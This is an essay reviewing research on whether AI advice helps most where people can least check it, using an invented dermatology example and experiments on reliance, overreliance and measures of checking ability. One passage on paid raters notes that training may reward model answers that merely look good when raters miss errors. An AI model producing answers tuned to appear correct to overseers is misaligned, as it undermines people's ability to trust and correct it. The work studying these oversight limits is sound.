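# Does AI assistance help most where people are least able to check it?

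## What would it mean for AI help and human checking to come apart?

AI systems now advise people in many kinds of work. They propose, for example, a diagnosis, a piece of code or an answer to a legal question, and a person accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. The advice should improve the person's decisions, and the person should catch the advice when it is wrong. But the cases where the advice helps may not be the cases where the person can tell whether it is wrong.

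A family doctor might find a dark, slightly uneven spot on a patient's back and be unable to tell whether it is a seborrheic keratosis, a common and harmless growth, or an early melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill. She photographs the spot, and an image-recognition program classifies it as benign with 96 percent confidence. If the answer is right, it spares the patient an operation and the doctor a guess. If it is wrong, she is unlikely to notice, because rejecting it would take much the same knowledge as diagnosing the spot herself. The mistake may take months to show, because after a benign result nobody removes the spot and sends it to a pathologist. A dermatologist who could identify the spot at a glance would gain almost nothing from the program, but she would notice if its answer looked wrong.

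Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, she asked which of a computer's decisions the operator monitoring an industrial plant should accept, if the computer makes those decisions because human judgment is not good enough. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the same problem with today's language models as a potential "dependency trap", in which people want AI help where expert human judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need human judgment to know whether the help is any good.

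### The claim in four steps

The doctor's predicament suggests a general claim, which can be more or less ambitious:

1. Advice brings its largest gains on cases that are hard for the person.
2. Checking ability is lowest on those same cases.
3. The two therefore move together, in opposite directions. As cases get harder for the person, the gain climbs to its peak while checking ability falls to its floor.
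4. On the cases at that end of the range, a human check adds nothing to the AI's own reliability.

The gain from AI advice is a person's accuracy with the AI minus their unaided accuracy on the same kind of case. Checking ability is how well a person tells correct AI output from incorrect output, which differs from how often they follow the AI. A doctor who accepts all AI output and a doctor who rejects all of it both have no checking ability.

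Each step can be true without the next. Advice can help most on hard cases that the person can still check. Suppose the program names a condition the doctor had forgotten. She can confirm the answer because she recognizes the condition's telltale border as soon as she looks for it.

Hard cases can also bring the largest gains and the worst checking without gains rising steadily as checking ability falls. Advice helps only where the AI is right and the person would have been wrong. So the gain may peak on moderately hard cases and shrink on the hardest, where the AI fails too, while people's ability to check keeps falling as cases get harder.

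A check can be useful even when the reviewer is poorly equipped to make it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 analysis of AI in policing, points out that people who review a narrow tool's output usually judge whether it makes sense given context the tool lacks, rather than checking the tool's workings. The family doctor may know that the patient's father died of melanoma and that the spot was not there in spring. She can overrule "benign" on those grounds even though she is no better at reading the photograph. The same analysis argues that this division of labor collapses for general-purpose AI, which automates the reviewer's own analysis instead of doing one narrow job beside it. That seems too strong, since a reviewer can still know things that nobody typed into the system, but the reviewer does have less to add as more of the context goes in.

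A human check raises reliability only if the person fixes more answers than they spoil, and to fix an answer they must both spot the error and have a better one to replace it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who hands tasks to an AI. When she detects an error, she redoes the task herself, with her usual chance of success. That chance is low on cases that are hard for her, so detecting the error helps little unless she can pass the case to a colleague. In the model, extra checking never lowers the chance of a right answer. But real checkers also reject correct answers, and doing this often enough would make the person and AI together less reliable than the AI alone.

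### Good teamwork without good checking

Researchers often judge a human-AI pair by complementarity, which means that the two together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that this standard is relative, because a poor doctor and a poor program can meet it by being less bad together than either is alone. People can also apply it only after they know the right answers. The standard also reveals little about checking, as some invented numbers show.

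Suppose the doctor sees 100 spots. She correctly recognizes 70 of them and knows that she does. She guesses on the other 30 and gets 15 right, so her unaided score is 85. The program is right 90 percent of the time on both groups, so it scores 90. If she trusts herself on the 70 and the program on the 30, she gets 70 plus 27, or 97 out of 100, which is better than either alone. Her whole gain comes from the 30 uncertain spots, where she catches none of the program's three mistakes and the pair is exactly as reliable as the program. The pair can therefore outperform both its members even when the strongest version of the four-step claim holds. Recchia and colleagues raise this rule, answering when one knows and deferring otherwise, as a way for a team to beat both its members without any skill at judging the model's arguments.

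Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice when the person would have been right without it. The doctor accepted three mistakes. If she had guessed instead, she might have got one or two of the three right, and only those count as overreliance. She would have got the rest wrong anyway. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly, as accepting inferior recommendations without the judgment to recognize when the AI is wrong. That makes poor checking ability part of the definition. The narrower definition is more useful for hard cases because it doesn't count a missed error as overreliance when the person is no worse off for missing it.

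### Whose difficulty?

A case is hard for a person when that person is likely to get it wrong without help. The same spot on a patient's back can therefore be hard for a family doctor to diagnose and easy for a dermatologist.

A case is hard for the AI when the AI is likely to get it wrong, perhaps because the photograph is blurred or because the training images included few examples of a rare tumor. The doctor can't directly see how likely an error is. She sees "96 percent", which may or may not reflect how often the program is right on spots like this one.

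In other cases, an answer takes a lot of time, money or expertise to verify, no matter who gave it. A biopsy would settle the doctor's question, but it requires a small operation and a wait for the laboratory. A dermatologist who already feels sure would need the same test to confirm the answer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) traces the cost of verification to slow feedback and scarce experts, and adds that some checks are still technically possible but no longer worth paying for.

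The worry about AI help is most serious for cases that are hard for the person, easy for the AI and difficult to verify. If a case is hard for both, the AI's advice is of little use, and a sensible clinic would refer the patient elsewhere. If it is hard only for the AI, the person probably knows enough to object.

When an answer is easy to check, it may not matter that the person could never have found it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) gives examples from university mathematics. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, so a student who has no idea how to find one can still multiply a proposed eigenvector by the matrix and see whether the result is a multiple of the original vector. The student can't check in this way whether a population grows exponentially or levels off, because there is no equation to put the answer back into. Judging the choice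 of model takes about as much competence as making it, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

Osano then argues that AI is most useful for exactly the tasks that lack an easy check. That goes too far as a general law, because a computer can check a research-level proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. The claim is much more plausible for open-ended modeling, or for a doctor with a photograph.

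### Three ways to check an answer

How costly a check is, and whether this person can carry it out at all, depends on what sort of check it is.

The most thorough way to check is to work the answer out again. The doctor sets the program's answer aside, examines the spot again and compares the two results. This takes all the skill that the original task requires, so it is weakest where she was unsure to begin with. Her second attempt will probably turn out like her first. Huang and colleagues place independent recomputation, outside cross-checks and calls to an expert among the forms of verification that take the most effort, after the quick early looks that catch only obvious errors.

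Alternatively, she can inspect the evidence for the answer. A quotation from a medical guideline, a worked calculation or a route drawn through a maze may let a reader confirm a result without reproducing it. But the evidence has to bear on whether the answer is correct. A colored patch over the part of the photograph that most influenced the program shows the doctor where to look, but she is still as unsure as before about what she is looking at. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) observe that a person without usable evidence must redo the task, trust the advice blindly or disregard it.

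*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, a 2025 paper on how false claims spread and get repaired, makes a similar distinction between kinds of error. Some false claims break the rules of arithmetic or contradict a source they cite, and are easy to detect. Detecting others takes essentially the same expertise as producing a correct answer. So the same reader may be well able to detect one error in a document and unable to detect the next.

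Last, she can judge the answer's plausibility or its source. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) reports interviews with users of a bird-identification app, who asked whether the species was common in the area and whether anyone had seen it there lately. These checks take little effort or skill at telling birds apart, but they count against every rare bird, even one that is really there. Similarly, a doctor who reasons that melanoma is uncommon will find "benign" plausible nearly every time.

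The doctor can judge the source by asking how often the program has been right before. This can help her decide whether to follow it in general, but she can't use it to pick out the one answer in ten that is wrong unless she also knows on what sort of case the program tends to fail. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people adjust their trust to both the source and the content of what they hear. *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, an introduction to his talk by PERITIA, a research project on trust in expertise, warns that an expert's arguments can still impress or intimidate an audience that cannot properly assess them. The warning also applies to fluent AI explanations, which may be meant as evidence but then work as credentials.

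### Two people whose checks others rely on

The doctor is an example of a professional who signs off AI advice. Huang and colleagues describe this arrangement as one in which a machine can carry out the task while a human remains responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, citing Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, on human intervention in automated decisions, and Article 14 of its AI Act, on human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that effective oversight depends on people being able to monitor a system and intervene when needed. The family doctor can intervene by ordering a biopsy, but she has no reason to order one for this patient rather than for any of the previous ten.

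One could answer that a signature has purposes besides catching errors. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes fields would need human endorsement even if an AI could verify its own output perfectly, because somebody has to accept responsibility. But the endorser described in that paper also understands the content. A doctor who signs without being able to judge the content gives the patient someone to hold responsible but very little extra protection.

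The other, less familiar setting is at companies that build language models, which pay people to rate the models' answers and use the ratings to train the next version or measure how good the current one is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that if raters cannot spot a certain kind of mistake, training may reward answers that merely look good. An error that a rater misses can then shape how the model answers everyone, rather than harming one patient as a doctor's missed error does.

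Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. The term's meaning has changed over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", which emphasizes using AI to strengthen the human judge, because "scalable" can also suggest reviewing many outputs.

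Deferring to the program on the 30 uncertain spots helped the doctor, raising her score from 85 to 97. But when a rater defers to the model whenever she is unsure, the grades she gives it in those cases are just the model's own opinion.

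## How can the value of advice and the ability to check it be measured?

Suppose the family doctor writes down her own verdict on a spot, benign or suspicious, before she looks at the program's. If the two verdicts agree, both are right or both are wrong, and we assume she keeps hers. The advice can therefore change her score only when they disagree. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one verdict is right in those cases, and switching helps her if it was the program's and hurts her if it was her own.

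Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure for each kind of disagreement. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and is the share in which she adopts the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the cases where she was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share in which she keeps her own. The gain from advice is then

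gain = P(AI right, person wrong) × RAIR − P(AI wrong, person right) × (1 − RSR)

where P means the share of all cases. The first product is the share of cases where she trades a wrong answer for a right one, and the second is the share where she does the reverse.

Many earlier experiments recorded only the final answer, and counted it as good reliance if it matched correct advice or differed from wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this credits a person for following advice that repeated what she already thought. It also does not separate overreliance from mistakes the person would have made anyway.

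### Following advice is not checking it

A person who can check advice switches often when the AI is right and seldom when it is wrong. The difference between those two switching rates is a natural measure of checking ability:

checking ability = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

A doctor who checks advice perfectly scores 1, while one who always switches, never switches or tosses a coin scores 0. A negative score would mean that wrong advice persuades the doctor more often than right advice.

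Either half of the measure can mislead by itself, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment illustrates. About 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their answer. Among those who saw the verdict without an explanation, RSR was about 72 percent, meaning they kept that share of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But RAIR was only about 30 percent, so they also kept about 70 percent of their wrong answers when the AI rightly disagreed. Their checking ability was therefore about 0.01. They tended to keep their first answer whether or not the AI was right, which looks like discernment if one counts only the cases where the AI was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39 percent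 and RSR hardly changed, which gives a checking ability of 0.08.

The same experiment shows how much the gain depends on the researchers' choice of cases. The program was right on 86 percent of reviews overall, but the researchers picked reviews for the experiment so that half its verdicts were wrong. People's accuracy fell by 1.6 points after they saw the advice without explanations. If the AI had been right 86 percent of the time, with errors independent of theirs, and they had switched at the same rates, the formula would give a gain of about 9 points without any improvement in their checking.

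Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how accurate a person can be if she cannot tell right advice from wrong. If she follows a randomly chosen share A of an AI's yes/no recommendations, her expected accuracy is A × (AI accuracy) + (1 − A) × (1 − AI accuracy). With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, her expected accuracy is 50 percent if she follows half its advice, 58 percent if she follows 70 percent of it, and 70 percent if she follows all of it. Following all the advice instead of half therefore adds 20 points without any checking, but her expected accuracy cannot exceed the AI's.

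People can handle more cases correctly because they follow the AI more often, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases that people handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the AI more, and this increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

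How often people follow advice also may not show why they decide badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as they do, but on the best possible cases. Any shortfall against this ideal comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. The paper reanalyzes an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, in which the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss, nearly all of which came from following it on the wrong questions. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since the ideal decision-maker knows more about each question than a person could, but telling people to trust the AI less would not have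 recovered much of it.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. The doctor sees 10,000 spots that are easy for her and 10,000 that are hard. The hard ones are also somewhat harder for the program. Her errors and the program's are independent, so the share of cases that both get wrong is her error rate times the program's.

| | Easy for the person | Hard for the person |
|---|---|---|
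| Person right without advice | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| AI right | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Only the AI right | 950 | 3,200 |
| Only the person right | 450 | 1,200 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 800 |
| RAIR | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| RSR | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers put right | 760 | 2,240 |
| Right answers given up | 45 | 600 |
| Person right with advice | 9,715 | 7,640 |
| **Gain from advice** | **7.15 points** | **16.4 points** |
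| **Checking ability** | **0.7** | **0.2** |
| **AI errors that survive** | **95 of 500 (19%)** | **1,400 of 2,000 (70%)** |

The gain more than doubles on the hard cases, while the doctor's ability to check the program falls by more than two-thirds. The arrangement therefore works best on the hard cases if we measure only the doctor's score, but worst if we measure how well the doctor catches the program's mistakes.

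Comparing the doctor with the program gives a third view. On the easy spots she is right 97.15 percent of the time with advice, against 95 percent for the program alone. By sticking to her own answer she corrects 405 of its errors and throws away 190 of its right answers. On the hard spots she corrects 600 errors but throws away 960 right answers, and so ends up at 76.4 percent against the program's 80. (Routing rules, which fix beforehand who decides which cases, try to exploit such differences.)

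On the hard spots, she gave up 600 right answers for wrong advice, which is overreliance, but she would have scored higher by accepting all of the program's advice. Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in how people usually talk about reliance. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little, yet researchers often trace most of the lost accuracy to wrong advice that people accepted. Her problem on the hard spots is that she can barely tell which advice to accept.

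Two other common measures would miss this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The doctor's agreement fraction falls from 94 percent on the easy spots to 84 percent on the hard ones, while her switch fraction rises from 57.5 to 64.5 percent, so she looks more independent on the hard spots by the first measure and more dependent by the second. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found each measure in eight of them. They note that neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

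The example assumes that people are worse at checking advice on hard cases, which is not always true. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the more able participants had higher RAIR and higher RSR on complex cases than on simple ones, so their ability to check advice rose with complexity. The formula still applies to them, and with numbers like theirs, the gain from advice and the ability to check it would rise together.

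### Shared mistakes and longer lists of answers

The example's most generous assumption is that the doctor and the program make errors independently. A blurred photograph can mislead both, and so can a melanoma that looks like a harmless growth.

Suppose the doctor and the program shared 300 errors on the easy spots instead of 50, with both accuracies unchanged. Each additional shared error removes one case where only the program was right and one where only the doctor was right. The gain therefore falls by the increase in shared errors (2.5 points) times her checking ability (0.7), or 1.75 points, from 7.15 to 5.4. Shared errors reduce the gain more for a good checker than for a poor one, who was making little use of the disagreements anyway.

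The effect on surviving errors is much larger. Now 320 of the program's 500 errors get through, or 64 percent instead of 19, although the doctor's RAIR, RSR and checking ability have not changed. Those measures cover only what she does when the program disagrees with her, and when they both make the same error, there is no disagreement to alert her.

Agreement can also make her surer than she should be. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both do, and their evidence is independent, it rises to 83.1 percent. But if the AI has only reread the evidence that the doctor used, the chance stays at 6.5 percent.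 Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people treat overlapping sources as if they were independent. In their model, this double counting can leave a person worse off with a weak AI than with none.

With more than two possible answers, the doctor and the program can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, she may say keratosis and the program ordinary mole when the spot is a melanoma. Switching to the program's answer would not help, but the disagreement may prompt her to look again and find the right answer herself. The formula then needs one more term that adds the cases where both were wrong and she ends up right, and another that subtracts the cases where both were right and she ends up wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the two initially agree, and they doubt that finding an answer neither had proposed should count as reliance. That is reasonable for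 a measure of reliance, but a measure of the advice's value should count a correct diagnosis that the disagreement prompted.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the doctor and the program can also disagree when both are wrong, which reveals some errors that a yes/no question would hide. Suppose each of the 800 hard spots that both got wrong had three equally tempting wrong diagnoses. The doctor and the program would name different ones about 533 times. She still would not know the right answer, but the disagreement would give her a reason to refer the patient.

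### Ceilings, floors and luck

The gain rises partly because people who are less accurate on their own have more room to improve. A person who is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one who is right 60 percent of the time can gain up to 40. If the doctor's unaided accuracy on the easy spots fell to 60 percent, and the program, RAIR and RSR stayed the same, her gain would rise from 7.15 points to 30.1, although neither the advice nor her use of it had improved.

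The choice of unit can reverse the comparison. In the invented example, the doctor gains more points on the hard spots, but the advice removes a larger share of her errors on the easy ones (71.5 percent, against 41 percent on the hard ones). Points are better for counting the patients who benefit, and the share of errors removed is better for judging how well she used the opportunity to improve.

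Low unaided accuracy also limits how much accuracy bad advice can take away. Someone who is right on only 10 percent of a set of cases can lose at most 10 percentage points, even if she follows all the bad advice. An experiment might therefore find very little overreliance on the hardest cases just because people had few right answers to give up. The estimate of RSR is also less precise on these cases. If the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 such cases and the person was right on a tenth of those 20, RSR is based on only two decisions.

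Researchers can also mismeasure the gain from advice if they sort cases by difficulty using the same answers that they use to measure the gain. Imagine 100 spots of identical difficulty, on each of which a doctor has a 70 percent chance of being right. She reads them once and gets 30 wrong, and a researcher labels those 30 "hard". She then reads all 100 again with a program that gives no information. By luck alone, she now gets about 21 of the "hard" ones right, an apparent gain of 70 points. She appears to lose 30 points on the "easy" ones. This is regression to the mean, in which results that were unusually bad or good by chance tend to be more ordinary the next time.

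Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed the same problem in real data when they sorted doctors instead of cases. They asked whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI benefited more from it. When they measured unaided error and benefit on the same X-rays, each additional point of error seemed to bring 0.36 points more benefit, a highly significant result. When they measured the two on separate sets of X-rays, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Researchers who sort cases by difficulty can take a similar precaution by having one group of people establish which cases are hard and measuring the gain in another group.

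Even when luck plays no part, people's starting point can be mistaken for an effect of the advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) describes a trip-planning experiment in which the apparent effect of complexity shrank after adjustment for people's first answers on the same cases.

### What makes a case hard, and what makes an answer right?

Raees and Papangelis observe that experiments on reliance often omit task difficulty. Researchers who include it have to choose how to measure it, and different measures can classify the same cases differently.

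The most direct measure is how many people get a case wrong without advice. If the right answer is unknown, researchers can measure how much people disagree instead, but this misses cases that everyone gets wrong in the same way, such as a melanoma that ten family doctors all call benign.

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. This identifies the cases that feel hard, which matters because people who feel unsure are more likely to look again or ask for help. It misses the cases where people are confidently wrong. The AI's stated confidence is evidence of how hard a case is for the AI, which may have little to do with how hard it is for the person.

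Experts can also grade how hard the cases are, but they should do so before they learn the answers. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, describe a malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The defense argued that the tumor was visible only to someone who already knew where it was, and that colleagues who said they would have seen it were judging with hindsight, but the patient won more than $800,000. An expert who already knows the diagnosis might similarly rate a very hard case as easy.

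All of these measures require researchers to know which answer was right. They judge this against a reference standard, the diagnosis or label they treat as correct. For a spot on the skin, the standard may come from a biopsy, but for many images it is the opinion of a few specialists, and specialists are least reliable on the hardest cases.

Wrong labels can make people seem worse at checking advice than they are. Suppose the doctor checked equally well on easy and hard spots, with an RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.9 on both, but one in ten labels on the hard spots was wrong at random. Some cases where she rightly followed the program would then count as relying on it too much, and some where she rightly overruled it would count as relying on it too little. Her measured checking ability on the hard spots would be about 0.51 instead of 0.7, and a researcher would wrongly report that checking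 gets worse with difficulty.

Yu and colleagues partly avoid this by using probabilities as their reference standard, so a doubtful X-ray is still treated as doubtful in the scoring. This works well for measuring how far a radiologist's estimate is from the reference. But RAIR and RSR require a definite right answer, so anyone calculating them has to either drop the doubtful cases or assign them a definite answer.

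### The same person twice, or two groups?

To calculate RAIR and RSR directly, researchers need each person's answer to the same case before and after the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own, so researchers could see which answers the advice changed. But Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to an answer they have already given, and that in much real work people have the AI's answer from the start.

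If giving a first answer makes people cling to it, these experiments will underestimate RAIR and overestimate RSR for ordinary use. The sum of the two is a safer measure of checking ability, because it stays the same if commitment to a first answer lowers the rates of switching to correct and incorrect advice by the same amount.

Researchers can instead have the same person read the cases twice, with and without AI, leaving time in between to forget them. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists first read 240 imaging studies without AI, then read them again with it up to 18 days later. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75.4 percent of studies without AI and 78.3 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the session with AI always came second, practice or memory could explain some of even that small improvement, especially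 since some second readings took place on the same day. Having half the readers start with the AI would at least have balanced the effect of order.

A third option is to avoid repeating cases, so that people can't remember a case from an earlier reading. In Yu and colleagues' study, 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with AI and 30 different ones without it, while another 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without it. Researchers can also assign separate groups to work with and without AI. This also prevents practice from affecting the comparison, but each group needs enough people for differences in skill to even out.

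The drawback is that nobody sees what a particular person would have decided about a particular case without the advice. Lehner and Yeo give an invented example in which AI changes 19.5 percent of a clinician's yes/no decisions, 11.5 percent for the better and 8 percent for the worse. Her accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points, just as it would if the AI improved 3.5 percent of her decisions and harmed none, so the two cases look the same in a comparison of overall scores.

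Researchers can learn more by separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. On the invented hard spots, the doctor's accuracy rises from 60 to 88 percent where the program is right. She gains 28 of the 40 points available, so her RAIR is 0.7. Where the program is wrong, her accuracy falls from 60 to 30 percent. She loses half her right answers, so her RSR is 0.5. Two separate groups would give the same figures if they were equally skilled and people kept their answers when the AI agreed with them. Measuring RSR still requires enough cases where the AI was wrong, and these are scarce with a good AI unless researchers deliberately add more.

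## Do people catch fewer AI errors when the decision is hard?

People accept more wrong answers from an AI when a decision is hard. They also make more mistakes of their own on hard decisions, so they would have given some of those wrong answers anyway. To separate these mistakes from the ones the AI caused, an experiment needs plenty of AI errors on both easy and hard cases, and a record of how people answer the same cases without AI.

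*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 200 laypeople recruited online. The participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They classified nine biographies by themselves, then 19 more with a simple AI classifier's prediction shown above the text. For about half of the participants, the program also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its prediction. Five of the 19 predictions were wrong. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

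The AI's mistakes came from a pool of 14 biographies. Each participant saw nine of these, chosen at random, without AI and the other five with it, so the researchers could compare aided and unaided answers to the same biographies, although no participant saw any biography twice.

They scored difficulty by how much unaided participants disagreed. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

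difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly across the five professions. It measures how divided people are between plausible answers, not how often they are wrong.

The paper's statistical models, converted into percentages for a typical participant, give these results for the 14 biographies:

| | Easy (3 biographies) | Medium (8) | Hard (3) |
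|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI's wrong answer** | | | |
| Without AI | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| With the AI's prediction | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| With prediction and explanation | 13% | 43% | 77% |
| **Chose the right answer** | | | |
| Without AI | 93% | 57% | 34% |
| With the AI's prediction | 78% | 43% | 18% |
| With prediction and explanation | 86% | 49% | 20% |

### How many of the errors came from the AI?

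People agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 21 percent of the time on the easy biographies and 74 percent of the time on the hard ones. But even without seeing the predictions, about half of participants chose the same wrong answers on the hard biographies, far more than on the easy ones. The researchers had tried to prevent this by dropping every biography on which the most common answer among 12 volunteers matched the AI's mistake. Twelve volunteers were too few for this to work on the hard biographies.

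Some of these answers were hardly mistakes. One of the three hard biographies describes a woman with a psychology degree who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI predicted "professor" but the label was "psychologist", so agreeing with the AI doesn't show that a participant was especially gullible.

The wrong predictions lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points at every level of difficulty. Measured in odds, they had the most influence on the easy biographies, where a wrong prediction made the odds of people choosing that answer about 6.4 times as high, compared with 2.6 times on the hard ones.

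However, people started with far fewer right answers on the hard biographies. Without explanations, people who got wrong advice kept about five-sixths of their right answers on the easy biographies, three-quarters on the medium ones and just over half on the hard ones. These shares approximate relative self-reliance (RSR). So when a decision is hard, wrong advice is more likely to mislead someone who would otherwise have been right.

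People may catch fewer AI errors on hard questions even if they pay just as much attention as on easy ones. Many right answers to a hard question are close to guesses, and someone who has guessed has little reason to keep their answer when a program that is usually right disagrees.

A lower RSR also doesn't by itself show that people checked the AI less well, since they may have followed it more often on hard biographies whether it was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out, because they analyzed only the wrong predictions. They included biographies the AI got right to make its accuracy realistic, but did not have participants sort those without AI.

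The experiment also compared only three easy biographies with three hard ones. Even on the hardest one, about half of the unaided participants agreed on an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about decisions where people can only guess.

### Do explanations help only on easy decisions?

When the words that influenced the AI were highlighted, people's agreement with its wrong predictions fell from 21 to 13 percent on the easy biographies, but did not fall on the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use the highlights to check the AI only if they already know the answer, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the highlights with. Someone who can see that a biography describes a schoolteacher, for example, will notice that the program relied on the wrong words. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

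This account is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The effect of explanations on agreement varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039; chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4 times in 100), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). The researchers also compared how much the AI raised agreement above the unaided level with and without explanations, and found no significant difference on easy, medium or hard biographies.

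The experiment therefore provides some evidence that explanations help on easy decisions, and almost none that they do harm on hard ones. There is much stronger evidence that people accept more wrong answers as decisions get harder.

Some kinds of difficulty may not make people catch fewer AI errors. A large maze takes more work than a small one but still has one clear solution. In an earlier experiment, explanations that made the AI's route easy to verify reduced overreliance on the AI in harder mazes.

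### Why do people defer?

Older research on advice-taking suggests that how hard a decision feels affects people's reliance on advice more than how complex it is. Among the studies Zhang and colleagues summarize, Parkes found in 2017 that people relied more on a computerized decision aid when a task felt difficult, rather than when it was objectively complex. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied more on an AI for cases unlike those in its training data, because they thought they were worse at such cases themselves. An AI is often less reliable on unfamiliar cases too, so people may rely on it most when they should trust it less.

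Earlier studies mostly find that people rely on AI more when decisions are harder, though the results are slightly less consistent than Zhang and colleagues conclude. In one study they cite, by Cao and Huang, people looked at the AI's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with them more often.

Some people knowingly defer to an AI when they are unsure. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how they had used an AI's advice. Of the workers whose answers they analyzed, 13 percent said they followed the advice when they could not decide. The family doctor in the earlier invented example scored higher by following this rule, but corrected none of the program's mistakes on the uncertain spots.

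Others may not notice that they are deferring more. In an optional survey after the biography experiment, participants' ratings of how much they had thought about the AI's predictions did not rise significantly with difficulty. Fewer than half of the participants answered, and they did so from memory, so this is only weak evidence that participants relied on the AI more without realizing it.

### When people and the AI fail on the same cases

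People are unlikely to correct an AI's error if they would have made it too. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. When they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, their accuracy on beer reviews rose from 82 to 89 percent, above the AI's 84 percent. Their accuracy rose by about a fifth of its unaided level on the law school questions, but by only about 2 percent on book reviews.

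The beer reviews and law school questions included many cases that the AI got right and people found hard, but the book reviews included few. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, the number of cases that only the AI gets right equals the number that only the person gets right, so a dataset with few cases where the AI can help also has few where the person can correct it.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain on book reviews to people and the AI making the same errors. But they also report that most people, working alone, were right on most of the reviews the AI got wrong, so shared errors may be only part of the explanation. People also used the AI less on book reviews, where 30 percent said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23 percent on beer reviews and 11 percent on the law school questions.

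*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example of shared errors, in which the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with and without a language model's verdict. They chose cases so that the model was right 80 percent of the time. Without AI, both groups were right on about 70 percent of all cases, but on only 46 to 48 percent of those the model got wrong, which is slightly worse than chance.

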